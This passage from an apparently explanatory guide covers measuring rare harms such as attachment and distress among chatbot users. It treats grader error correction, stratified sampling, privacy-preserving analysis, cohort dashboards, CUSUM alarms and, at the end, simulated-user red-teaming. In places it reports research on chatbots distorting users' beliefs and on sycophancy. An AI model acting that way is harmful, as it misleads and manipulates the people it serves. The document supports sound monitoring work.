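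An overall agreement rate would be nearly useless for such rare signs. If two clinicians each mark one conversation in a thousand and never mark the same one, they still agree on 99.8% of conversations. Wren should look only at conversations that at least one clinician marked and measure how often the other marked them too.

### What the grader gets wrong

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so the operator gives the taxonomy to a language model and has it label them. At Pinterest, this grader returns a label, a short reason and a confidence rating. Dobi and colleagues estimate that it cut the time needed for labeling about 15-fold and the cost more than 10-fold. Three numbers describe how well a grader works:

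- **Sensitivity:** of the users who show the sign, the share that the grader flags.
- **Specificity:** of the users who don't show it, the share that the grader correctly leaves alone. The remainder is the false-positive rate.
- **Positive predictive value:** of the users the grader flags, the share who really show the sign.

Suppose Wren has a million weekly users, of whom 0.15% show signs of heightened attachment, and a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity.

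| | Show the sign | Don't show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 4,993 | 6,343 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 993,507 | 993,657 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The grader flags 0.634% of users, more than four times the true prevalence, and only about 21% of its flags are correct. Its false-positive rate is just 0.5%, but that rate applies to nearly all users because so few show the sign. On a test set in which half the users showed the sign, more than 99% of its flags would be correct. A good result on a balanced test set therefore doesn't mean that the grader's flags in live traffic are reliable.

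Dobi and colleagues make the same point with a rarer violation. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. They therefore adjust the grader's instructions mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping sensitivity above a set minimum.

A grader that is good enough to count cases may not be good enough to act on individual ones. If Wren contacted everyone its grader flagged, about four in five would have shown no such sign. That may be acceptable if the response is a discreet link to a helpline. Anthropic, for example, runs a small classifier on active Claude.ai conversations to detect signs of suicide or self-harm risk and direct people to support. Alerting a teenager's parents is a much more serious step than showing a link.

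Outsiders can sometimes test whether a live detector misses cases. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and promised to notify parents of dangerous chats. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers at the nonprofit Common Sense Media explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and received no alerts. OpenAI replied, according to 凤凰网, that the link can take hours to become active and that most of the tests had probably ended before then. Common Sense answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had produced alerts. The test doesn't show whether the detector missed the conversations or a later step held back the alerts. It also doesn't measure false alarms, which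 only the operator can count.

### Correcting the count

If the operator knows the grader's error rates, it can work backward from the share of users flagged to the share who show the sign. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation. Let $\pi$ be the true prevalence, $p$ the share flagged, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. The flagged users are the true cases that the grader caught plus the other users it flagged by mistake:

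$$p = Se\,\pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

For Wren this is (0.00634 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1), which recovers the true 0.15%. In practice Wren has to estimate the two error rates, and a small mistake in estimating specificity changes the result a lot. The table shows the formula's results for the same 0.634% flag rate under different assumptions.

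| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.5% (both correct) | 0.150% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 0.169% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 0.261% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 0.038% |
| 90% | 99.3% | −0.074% |

An error of ten percentage points in sensitivity changes the answer by about an eighth, while an error of only a tenth of a point in specificity changes it by about three-quarters. The last row is impossible because the formula turns negative whenever the share flagged is below the assumed false-positive rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the correction to a model that judged whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, replaced such results with zero. An operator that does this should mark the result as "too small to measure", since people reading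 a dashboard could take a zero to mean that no harm was found.

That peer-review study also shows why rare signs require so many labels. Its model correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%, but with so few pairs, the actual false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. This uncertainty matters less for common signs, but if only 0.15% of users show a sign, even a 1% false-positive rate would produce far more false positives than true ones. To estimate a specificity of 99.5% to within 0.1 percentage points, Wren would need human labels for about 19,000 users who don't show the sign. At two minutes each, that would take more than 600 hours, and the corrected prevalence could still be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.26%.

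Any published figure should include this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* estimated it by simulation, repeatedly redrawing the papers in its sample, redrawing the sensitivity and specificity from the range that the labeled examples allowed, and applying the formula. The spread of the 10,000 results gave the interval. Wren could do the same with users in place of papers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a method for dividing a limited number of human labels to make the interval as short as possible. For a rare sign, most of the labels should go to people who don't show it, because most of the uncertainty comes from specificity.

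The correction is also unreliable when a grader is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result becomes unstable when the denominator, $Se + Sp - 1$, is small. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader of AI agents handling customer transactions that caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns and, in one batch, flagged none. No formula can recover a prevalence from zero flags, so a very low count from a grader with poor or unknown sensitivity is not evidence of safety.

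The error rates must also be measured on the same unit as the count, as *Catching One in Five* stresses. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and Wren counts a user as affected if any message that week is flagged. If the errors are independent, someone who sends 50 harmless messages has a 4.9% chance of a false flag, compared with 0.5% for someone who sends five. Heavy users would then appear more distressed even if they were not. Wren should have clinicians judge whole user-weeks, meaning everything one user wrote in a week, and compare those judgments with the grader's results for the same user-weeks.

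Anthropic accounted for heavy users when sampling conversations for its study of personal guidance. It drew 1 million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000.

A new chat model can invalidate an old correction. If version B writes more warmly than version A, the grader may mistake its warmth for attachment on the user's side, and its specificity will fall for B alone. Reusing A's error rates would then make B look harmful. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reuse is valid only if the grader makes the same errors on both models. The paper also considers an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the rate that people found in a labeled sample:

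$$\pi = h + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $h$ is the rate according to the human labels, and the two $p$ terms are the grader's flag rates in all the traffic and in the labeled sample. The weight $\lambda$ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. A grader that flags too many people does so in both, so most of its error cancels. However, Wren needs new human labels for each version.

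### Labeling more of the suspicious conversations

Reading a random sample would waste most of the clinicians' time. If they read the conversations of 3,000 randomly chosen Wren users, they should expect to find four or five users with the sign, and their estimate of its prevalence would typically be off by about 0.07 percentage points, which is half the prevalence.

In stratified sampling, evaluators group users by the grader's score, label a larger share of the high-scoring group, and then reweight the results so that each group counts in proportion to its true size. Wren's clinicians could use the same 3,000 labels on 1,000 of the 6,343 flagged users and 2,000 of the 993,657 others. Each labeled user would then represent 6.3 users in the flagged group and 497 in the other. If the clinicians confirmed the sign in 213 of the 1,000 flagged users they labeled, Wren would estimate that about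 1,350 flagged users show it.

The 150 users whom the grader missed are harder to count. In about three weeks out of four, none of them will be among the 2,000, and the overall estimate will be 0.135%. When one is, that person adds 497 to the total and the estimate jumps to 0.185%. Averaged over many weeks, the estimate is correct, and its typical error falls to about 0.03 points. Wren could reduce the jumps by creating a middle group of users who scored just below the threshold, where most of the missed cases probably are, and labeling more of that group.

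In this design, the grader only affects whose conversations the clinicians are more likely to read. The count is based on the clinicians' judgments, so Wren doesn't need to know the grader's specificity. A poor grader makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Pinterest uses a continuous version of the same idea. Leaving out the adjustment for how many people viewed each item, Dobi and colleagues make the chance of selecting an item proportional to

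$$w = s^{\gamma} + \epsilon$$

where $s$ is a risk score from an existing safety model, $\gamma$ controls how strongly the sample favors high scores, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that gives every item some chance of selection. Each selected item then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. In a year of daily use, the method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone.

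Favoring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with a prevalence of 0.5%, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, but raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times wider than at 1, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the result. When the researchers made the risk score less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the intervals widened by up to 63%.

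Pinterest's counts still contain labeling errors because a language model assigns the labels. As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured prevalence. Wren's grader is far above that threshold, with a false-positive rate nearly 80% of its flag rate.

### Detecting a change in the grader

A rise in flags may mean that more users are in trouble or that the grader has changed, since model suppliers update their models and operators rewrite the instructions. Suppose the specificity of Wren's grader falls from 99.5% to 99.4% between March and June while users stay the same. The share flagged rises from 0.634% to 0.734%. If Wren keeps using the March specificity in its correction, the estimated prevalence rises from 0.15% to 0.26%, and the team may roll back a harmless update.

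To help find the cause, Wren runs the grader on the same set of human-labeled conversations every month. Because the conversations and labels don't change, any lasting change in the results must come from the grader. If it wrongly flagged 100 of 20,000 harmless user-weeks in March and 120 in June, Wren should look at which verdicts changed. Perhaps in June the grader flagged 25 user-weeks it hadn't flagged in March and cleared 5 that it had. Random variation would be very unlikely to produce such an uneven split.

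A fixed labeled set goes out of date as users adopt new slang and new chat models write in new ways. Pinterest also sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and periodically refreshes its labeled sets. If the grader performs as well as before on the old set but worse on new conversations, the conversations have changed. Pinterest keeps the grader on a fixed model version where possible and tests every new version before using it.

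When an alert goes off, Dobi and colleagues relabel the same items and send those that most influence the estimate to experts before accepting that the change is real. They are especially wary of increases, because errors in counting rare events mostly push the figure up. If the change came from a grader error, they recalculate the affected days. Relabeling would also help with the comparability problem that OpenAI warns about. An operator that changes its taxonomy can apply both the old and new versions to the same weeks and publish both results, so readers can see how much of the difference comes from the definition.

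### What a privacy-preserving system hides

Counting these signs means analyzing conversations that people would not want a stranger to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that lets Anthropic's analysts study conversations without seeing them. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights.

Clio first uses a model to extract attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, while leaving out private details. It converts these descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then groups conversations with similar descriptions into clusters. A model writes a title and summary for each cluster, again without private details. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a final check removes any summary that still contains private information. It also arranges the clusters into broader categories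 for browsing.

Clio shows the analyst the titles, summaries and sizes of the remaining clusters, which the analyst can compare by attributes such as language or number of turns. It hides the raw conversations, the accounts they came from, the descriptions of individual conversations and all the small clusters. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. An audit of a run on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters.

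Tamkin and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) reports that an attacker can still extract private information from such a system. Anthropic later gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from clusters it planned to publish. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the researchers identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially in response.

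Raising the minimum cluster size will protect users better but make rare signs even harder to see. If 0.07% of a sample of 250,000 conversations showed signs of psychosis or mania, that would be 175 conversations. Split evenly among five topics, they would form clusters of 35, and a minimum of 50 would hide them all. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior. For safety investigations, Anthropic removes the size limits and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results to individual accounts.

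Even large clusters are a poor basis for estimating prevalence. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. The summaries also tend to exaggerate. In one of Anthropic's examples, ordinary agreement with a user may be described as "uncritical sycophancy". If an analyst asks what went wrong in each conversation and provides no "nothing notable" option, the model will find a fault in every one. Anthropic also says that its published accuracy figures don't apply to questions about users' emotional states, because it had not validated those questions. To measure how common something is, it recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories and using clusters only to explore what each category contains.

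Clusters are more useful for finding a grader's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged each cluster with how concerning another model judged it to be. They found that the classifiers flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons as harmful and often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation. Wren could use the same comparison to find groups of novelists or worried friends whom its grader mistakes for people in distress.

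Hiding conversations from analysts makes errors harder to catch. In 2026, research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each used the system to study about 250,000 conversations. They tested their questions on a public set of chats, where they could check the answers against the text. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, because the public chats were more casual and creative.

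Wren faces the same difficulty with its error rates, since clinicians can't measure specificity without reading thousands of ordinary users' conversations. It could ask the 4,000 people in its wellbeing study for separate permission to read theirs. Over 12 weeks they would provide up to 48,000 user-weeks, though several weeks from one person are less informative than as many weeks from different people. Those who agree may also write differently from those who refuse. If the grader's specificity is 99.4% for the volunteers and 99.5% for everyone else, and Wren uses the volunteers' figure to correct its estimate for everyone else, it will report a prevalence of about 0.04% instead of the true 0.15%.

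## Building cohort dashboards and separating real change from noise

One week's prevalence is hard to interpret on its own, so Wren has to compare weeks, model versions and groups of people to find out whether users are getting worse. Even with a perfect grader, an average can rise or fall without any individual changing. Wren guards against such false trends mainly through how it stores its data.

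### One row per user per week

The dashboard draws on a table with one row per user per week. These invented rows cover three weeks for a user who joined in March and one week for a user who joined in June.

| User | Week of | Cohort | Assigned version | Messages sent | Flagged for reliance | WHO-5 | Grader version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4821 | 1 June | March start, light use, lonely | A | 22 | No | 52 | 3 |
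| 4821 | 8 June | March start, light use, lonely | B | 61 | Yes | Not asked | 3 |
| 4821 | 15 June | March start, light use, lonely | B | 0 | Nothing to grade | Not asked | 3 |
| 7730 | 15 June | June start, new user, not lonely | B | 9 | No | 64 | 3 |

Wren sets the cohort labels once and never updates them. The version column holds the version Wren assigned, even if the user's phone was slow to switch. The number of messages measures the user's exposure to that version. The grader version helps Wren spot a rise that began when the grader changed.

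Wren creates a row for 15 June even though User 4821 sent nothing that week. This row is the easiest to leave out, because a table built from app activity would have no record of her. She would then drop out of every average.

The dashboard should offer four views of this table. One groups users by the month they joined, which separates the effects of long use from those of an update in a way that a single line for all users can't. Suppose reliance normally starts to climb in a user's third month. It will then climb in May for people who joined in March, and in June for people who joined in April. If an update is the cause, reliance will climb in both groups in the same calendar week.

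The view by model version compares A and B within the same week, so that holidays and news affect both. The view by intensity of use is included because the warning signs in the OpenAI and MIT trial appeared among the heaviest users. The last view groups people by how vulnerable they were before their first conversation, for example by whether they scored 50 or below on WHO-5, because the app may have affected later scores. Low scores tend to recover on their own, so Wren should compare vulnerable users on B with vulnerable users on A, not with their own starting scores.

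Combining all four views leaves too few people in each group. Twelve start months, two versions, three levels of use and two levels of vulnerability make 144 groups. With a million users, each group would have about 7,000 people, and a sign with a prevalence of 0.15% would appear in about ten of them. Chance alone would typically change that count by three from week to week.

### When the mix of users changes

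Suppose the grader flags 0.2% of light users and 1.0% of heavy users, and neither rate changes between March and June. Over the same months, heavy users grow from 10% to 20% of all users.

| | Share in March | Share in June | Flag rate in both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 90% | 80% | 0.2% |
| Heavy users | 10% | 20% | 1.0% |
| All users | 100% | 100% | 0.28% in March, 0.36% in June |

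The overall rate rises by more than a quarter although the rate in each group is flat. The remedy is to standardize, which means calculating every month's rate as if the mix had stayed the same:

$$R(t) = \sum_g w_g\, r_g(t)$$

Here $r_g(t)$ is the flag rate of group $g$ in month $t$, and $w_g$ is that group's share in a reference month, such as March. With March's shares, June's rate is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 1.0%, or 0.28% again. If the rate among light users had also risen to 0.25%, June's raw rate would be 0.40% and its standardized rate 0.325%. Changes within the groups would then account for 0.045 percentage points of the 0.12-point rise, and the change in mix would account for the other 0.075.

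Standardizing can also hide real harm. Suppose nobody joined or left between March and June, and version B turned one light user in nine into a heavy user. In a population of a million, 100,000 people would move from a flag rate of 0.2% to one of 1.0%, adding 800 flagged users. Standardizing by current use would give a rate of 0.28% and hide that increase. If Wren instead groups people by their use before B arrived, the standardized rate is 0.36%, which correctly includes the increase. People who joined later have no earlier use, so they need a separate group.

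Anthropic's data show how hard it is to rule out a change in mix. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that Claude could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The rates that The Decoder reported come from one week of the study's conversations, in December 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so to measure a trend the researchers used 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ran from October 2024 to November 2025, with about 42,857 in each full month.

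Moderate or severe potential became more common over the period, with a sharp rise around June 2025, although the rates stayed below 10%. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief reached about 1% of rated conversations by August and then partly declined. Sampling noise can't explain much of this, because with 42,857 conversations a month, a rate of 5% has a margin of error of only about 0.2 points. The grader also stayed the same, with the same models labeling every month under the same instructions, though the style of newer Claude versions may affect their labels.

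Software development made up a shrinking share of the rated conversations, while the share grew for the six riskiest topics, which included mental health and personal relationships. Sharma and colleagues found that the rates had also risen within those six topics, so the shift in topics can't be the whole explanation.

A change in who submits ratings could also raise the measured rate. Suppose 1,000 ratings include 400 complaints about basic failures and 30 disempowering conversations, a rate of 3%. If better models halve the complaints, the same 30 conversations are 3.75% of the remaining 800. Thumbs-up ratings rose from 76% to 84% of all ratings in a year, as they would if complaints fell. Users may also have become more willing to disclose their troubles. The disempowerment rate rose around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it did so over several months, and a change in the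 model alone should have caused a more sudden increase. The trend is a good reason to investigate but fairly weak evidence that Claude got worse. The study analyzed each conversation separately, so it couldn't show whether the same people's conversations had changed. A table like Wren's would allow that check.

### When lonelier users leave

Users who leave distort averages in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 users fill in a loneliness questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. 700 of them score 40 and 300 score 60, for a mean of 46. Over the next month, half of the lonelier group leaves. The remaining 850 people answer exactly as before, but the mean on the dashboard falls to 43.5, as if the app had reduced loneliness.

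Comparing each person's score with their own earlier score removes this illusion, since the average change among the 850 is zero. But this comparison leaves out the 150 who left, and they may have left because things were going badly. If each of them became 10 points lonelier, the true mean for the original 1,000 is 47.5. The dashboard would show an improvement of 2.5 points even though the original users had become 1.5 points lonelier on average.

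This is why Wren emails its later surveys. It can survey a random sample of the people who left instead of all of them. If it picks 60 of the 150 at random and all 60 answer, each answer counts for 2.5 people and the estimate is sound. Usually many won't answer. If nobody does, Wren can be certain only that the mean lies between 37 (if everyone who left scored 0) and 52 (if they all scored 100). That range is uncomfortably wide to publish, but it shows how much the result depends on the missing 15%.

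An A/B test doesn't solve the problem if the analysis covers only people who stayed active. The version can affect who stays, and the remaining groups are then no longer alike despite random assignment, as with the adjustment for usage in the OpenAI and MIT trial. Suppose 1,000 people with the scores above get version A and another 1,000 with the same scores get version B. If nobody leaves A and half the lonelier users leave B, the active users average 46 on A and 43.5 on B. B appears to reduce loneliness, but its average is lower only because it caused lonelier users to leave.

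The error can also go in the opposite direction. If a version makes lonely people reluctant to leave, they stay in its average and make it look worse than a version they abandon. Comparing everyone assigned to A with everyone assigned to B, including those who stopped using the app in the first week, addresses both cases.

This is possible for survey scores, though laborious. It is harder for flag rates, because people who have left write nothing for the grader to read. Dividing by all assigned users instead of active ones doesn't help, since a version that drives distressed people away will have fewer flags either way. Wren should show the share of users who left next to every flag rate, and be suspicious of a fall in flags when more users left in the same weeks.

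### Keeping some users on the old version

Even with a fixed mix and complete follow-up, a difference in a before-and-after comparison may come from exam season rather than the update. A held-back group avoids this problem. When Wren releases B, it leaves a random 5% of users on A for some weeks. Both groups experience the same events, and the same grader labels both.

Of a million users, 50,000 would stay on A. If A's flag rate is 0.28% and B's is 0.36%, chance would typically move the measured difference by about 0.024 percentage points, so a real difference of 0.08 percentage points would stand out within a week.

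Keeping a group of users on an old version for longer can reveal damage that builds up over several releases. Suppose each of four updates lowers average WHO-5 scores by half a point. Wren designed its wellbeing study to detect a drop of 2 points, so it would probably pass each update. Comparing the newest version with the group still on A would show the full 2-point drop. Wren must keep running an old model to make this comparison. It must also end the comparison when B fixes a known safety fault in A, because it can't ethically keep people on the faulty version.

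In a staggered rollout, everyone gets the new version, but at randomly chosen times. Wren might divide its users into four random groups and switch one group each week. If B raises the flag rate, the rate should rise in each group the week that group switches, whereas a rise caused by a celebrity's suicide should appear in all four groups at once. This works for effects that appear within days. Reliance that takes two months to develop will show up only in a comparison with people who stayed on the old version that long.

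HH reached all users within two days, which left almost no time for such a comparison.

### Control charts and CUSUM

Someone then has to decide which changes on the dashboard to investigate. Manufacturers' standard tool for this is a control chart, which plots a measure over time with a line at its normal level and limits three standard deviations above and below. They investigate any point outside the limits.

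Suppose Wren's standardized flag rate has averaged 0.28% over the past year, with a standard deviation of 0.02 points from week to week. The limits are 0.22% and 0.34%. Wren has to calculate the standard deviation from its own past weeks. The textbook formula for a proportion gives only 0.005 points for a million users, because it includes only sampling noise, not the effects of holidays, news and the weather. Limits based on that formula would set off an alarm in about four out of ten ordinary weeks.

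A control chart judges every point separately, so it is slow to notice a small, lasting rise. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the small excesses. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page, and ISO's *Control charts* (2021) sets out procedures for using it in quality control. For detecting a rise, the calculation is

$$S(t) = \max\bigl(0,\; S(t-1) + x(t) - \text{target} - k\bigr)$$

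where $x(t)$ is this week's rate and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when $S$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Each week adds the amount by which the rate exceeds the target plus the allowance, or subtracts the shortfall, and $S$ never drops below zero, so a long good spell can't mask a later problem.

According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, $k$ is generally half the shift that the operator wants to detect quickly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives half a standard deviation for $k$ and four standard deviations for $h$ as common choices. For Wren, $k$ is then 0.01 points and $h$ is 0.08. In the series below, version B arrives in week 4.

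| Week | Flag rate (%) | Rate minus 0.29 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | +0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.31 | +0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.32 | +0.03 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.30 | +0.01 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.31 | +0.02 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.32 | +0.03 | 0.10 (alarm) |

No single week comes near the control chart's limit of 0.34%, but CUSUM signals a change in week 10. $S$ was last at zero in week 3, which suggests that the change began around then. The textbook chapter estimates the new level as the target + $k$ + $S/n$, where $n$ is the number of weeks since $S$ was last zero. Here that is 0.28 + 0.01 + 0.10/7, or about 0.304%.

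The average run length is the expected number of points before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real shift. SAS, a statistical software company, publishes run lengths for many combinations of $k$ and $h$. The table gives some of them in weeks, with $k$, $h$ and the shifts in standard deviations (SD). The first row, for a control chart with only an upper limit, follows from the normal distribution.

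| Alarm | No change | Rise of 0.5 SD | Rise of 1 SD | Rise of 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart, limit at 3 | 741 | 161 | 44 | 6.3 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4 | 335 | 27 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 931 | 38 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 8 | 737 | 29 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| CUSUM, k = 1, h = 2.5 | 716 | 68 | 13.4 | 3.3 |

For Wren, a rise of one standard deviation means 200 more flagged users each week. The control chart would take 44 weeks on average to detect this rise, while CUSUM with $h$ = 4 would take about eight. The control chart is slightly faster for very large jumps, so operators often run both.

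Eight weeks is still a long time. Any weekly chart would have been too slow to catch the problem with HH, which OpenAI began withdrawing three days after the rollout finished. In the days after a release, Wren needs daily counts and a comparison with the held-back group. CUSUM is better suited to slow deterioration that nobody complains about.

It can also help after a rollback, when the operator wants to know quickly whether the fix worked. The textbook chapter describes starting $S$ at half of $h$ instead of at zero. In a chart that watches for both rises and falls, with $h$ = 5, this "head start" cuts the average wait to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 points to 6.35. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 points to 430.

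All these run lengths assume that weeks are independent, but a user in a bad spell may be flagged for several weeks in a row, so Wren's false alarms will come sooner than the table suggests. Wren should run its alarm on past weeks with no known problem, count how often it goes off, and adjust $h$. *KAISEN* (2026), which tested drift alarms on clinical risk models, supports this advice. It tried thresholds of 4, 6 and 8 standard deviations in 48 runs with an artificial shift, and none caught the shift every time. It recommends no default threshold. Operators should set an acceptable rate of false alarms in advance, calibrate the threshold on their own population, and recalibrate when that population changes.

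*KAISEN* also found that the noisiest data stream, where the shift was hardest to see, received the highest threshold. Small groups of vulnerable users have the same problem. In a group of 20,000 with a flag rate of 1%, sampling noise alone typically moves the weekly rate by 0.07 percentage points, so the rate has to reach about 1.21% before a control chart signals a change. Wren could reasonably set a lower threshold for this group and accept more false alarms.

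### Repeated looks and many panels

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive if the team checks the result once. If the team checks an A/B test ten times as data comes in, and stops as soon as the result is significant, the chance of a false positive rises to about 19%. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) compared several ways of repeatedly checking a deployed model. Naive repeated testing produced many false alarms, while schemes based on CUSUM kept the false alarm rate at roughly the intended 5%.

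Another solution is an anytime-valid test, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the team looks. One way to build such a test resembles a series of bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. The operator starts with a stake of 1 and updates it each day:

$$W(t) = W(t-1)\,\bigl(1 + \lambda\,(x(t) - m)\bigr)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the day's rate, $m$ is the highest average rate the operator considers acceptable, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, between 0 and $1/m$. If the true rate is $m$ or lower, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An operator who raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, however long the test runs. However, the alarm is slower than it would be with a single test at a planned date. CUSUM, by contrast, will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long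 enough, and $h$ determines how long that takes on average. CUSUM suits a dashboard that runs indefinitely, while the anytime-valid test suits a comparison between two versions.

Monitoring many panels raises the chance of a false alarm, just as checking one panel many times does. If Wren sets a CUSUM alarm with $h$ = 4 on each of 40 panels, it should expect a false alarm about every eight weeks, and staff may start to ignore the alarms. With $h$ = 6, the average time between false alarms on one panel rises from 335 weeks to 2,553, so the 40 panels together produce one about every 64 weeks. However, detecting a rise of one standard deviation then takes 12 weeks instead of eight. For the betting test, Wren can divide the permitted risk of a false alarm among the panels (a Bonferroni correction). To keep the total risk at 5% across 40 panels, each panel's stake must reach 800 to trigger an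 alarm.

Wren might keep $h$ = 4 for a few panels chosen in advance, such as suicide risk and reliance among users who were vulnerable at the start, and use $h$ = 6 for the rest.

### An alarm tested on three years of Reddit posts

Outsiders can't see an operator's table, but they can track what users write in public. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, from December 2022 to November 2025, for *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network that finds recurring patterns in data, to identify 128 features of the posts. They set aside the generic and irrelevant features and had a language model label every post for the remaining 86.

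Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. To date the changes, the researchers described each feature's share as a line that could bend only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases:

$$\lambda(t) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \gamma_j \max(0,\, t - \tau_j)$$

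Release $j$ happened on date $\tau_j$, and $\gamma_j$ is the change in slope on that date. Dai and colleagues refitted the line to 100 random resamplings of the posts and kept only the slope changes that appeared in at least half of them. The slope increased for both features on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Since the slope could change only on listed dates, the model would have assigned a change a few weeks earlier or later to the same day. ChatGPT's memory feature had launched in April 2024, and Dai and colleagues don't claim that GPT-4o caused the rise.

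A topic's share of posts can rise because other topics fade, and beginners' questions did become rarer. But this can't be the main reason therapy posts rose from 0.7% to 3.0% of the total. If the number of therapy posts had stayed constant, the total would have had to fall by about three-quarters, and the overall volume of posts followed none of these trends.

The researchers then asked when a monitor running at the time would have detected a change. Each day, the monitor tested whether a feature had become more than 5% more common than in the past, using anytime-valid tests with a total false-alarm risk of 10%. The earliest alert for therapy came on 29 October 2024, 24 weeks after the release of GPT-4o and six months before OpenAI withdrew HH.

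This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which feature to watch. The monitor would have raised an alert about users' gratitude toward ChatGPT at around the same time, and probably no one would have thought it important. The definition of the feature mattered more than the statistics. With the features learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, no test raised an alert about therapy, because the early version of that feature fitted later posts too poorly. Correcting for more features typically delayed the alert by only a few weeks. An operator would probably gain more from revising its measures over time than from adjusting thresholds.

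A rise in these posts is also not the same as a rise in harm. Among posts about therapy but not companionship, 20% were stories of a positive effect, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Reddit's users are younger, more often male and better educated than the population, and they post about what they think is worth posting. The shares therefore can't be used to estimate prevalence.

User posts can show how strongly some people feel. In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, 1,332 posts complained about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least 30% of those posts involved emotional support or attachment, although by OpenAI's count such uses made up less than 2% of messages. Posts about companionship were more than twice as likely as the average post to mention a recent decline in quality, while posts about therapy were only a third as likely.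 Of the 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, only 364 were about both. A dashboard with a single panel for "emotional use" would average together people who react to updates very differently.

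## Running repeated adversarial tests with simulated users

A dashboard shows faults only after release, so Wren also needs a red-team harness to look for them beforehand. One language model plays troubled users in long conversations with each new version, and another grades the replies. Clinicians can do both jobs, often better, but they can't repeat several hundred conversations every time an engineer edits a prompt.

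### The parts of a harness

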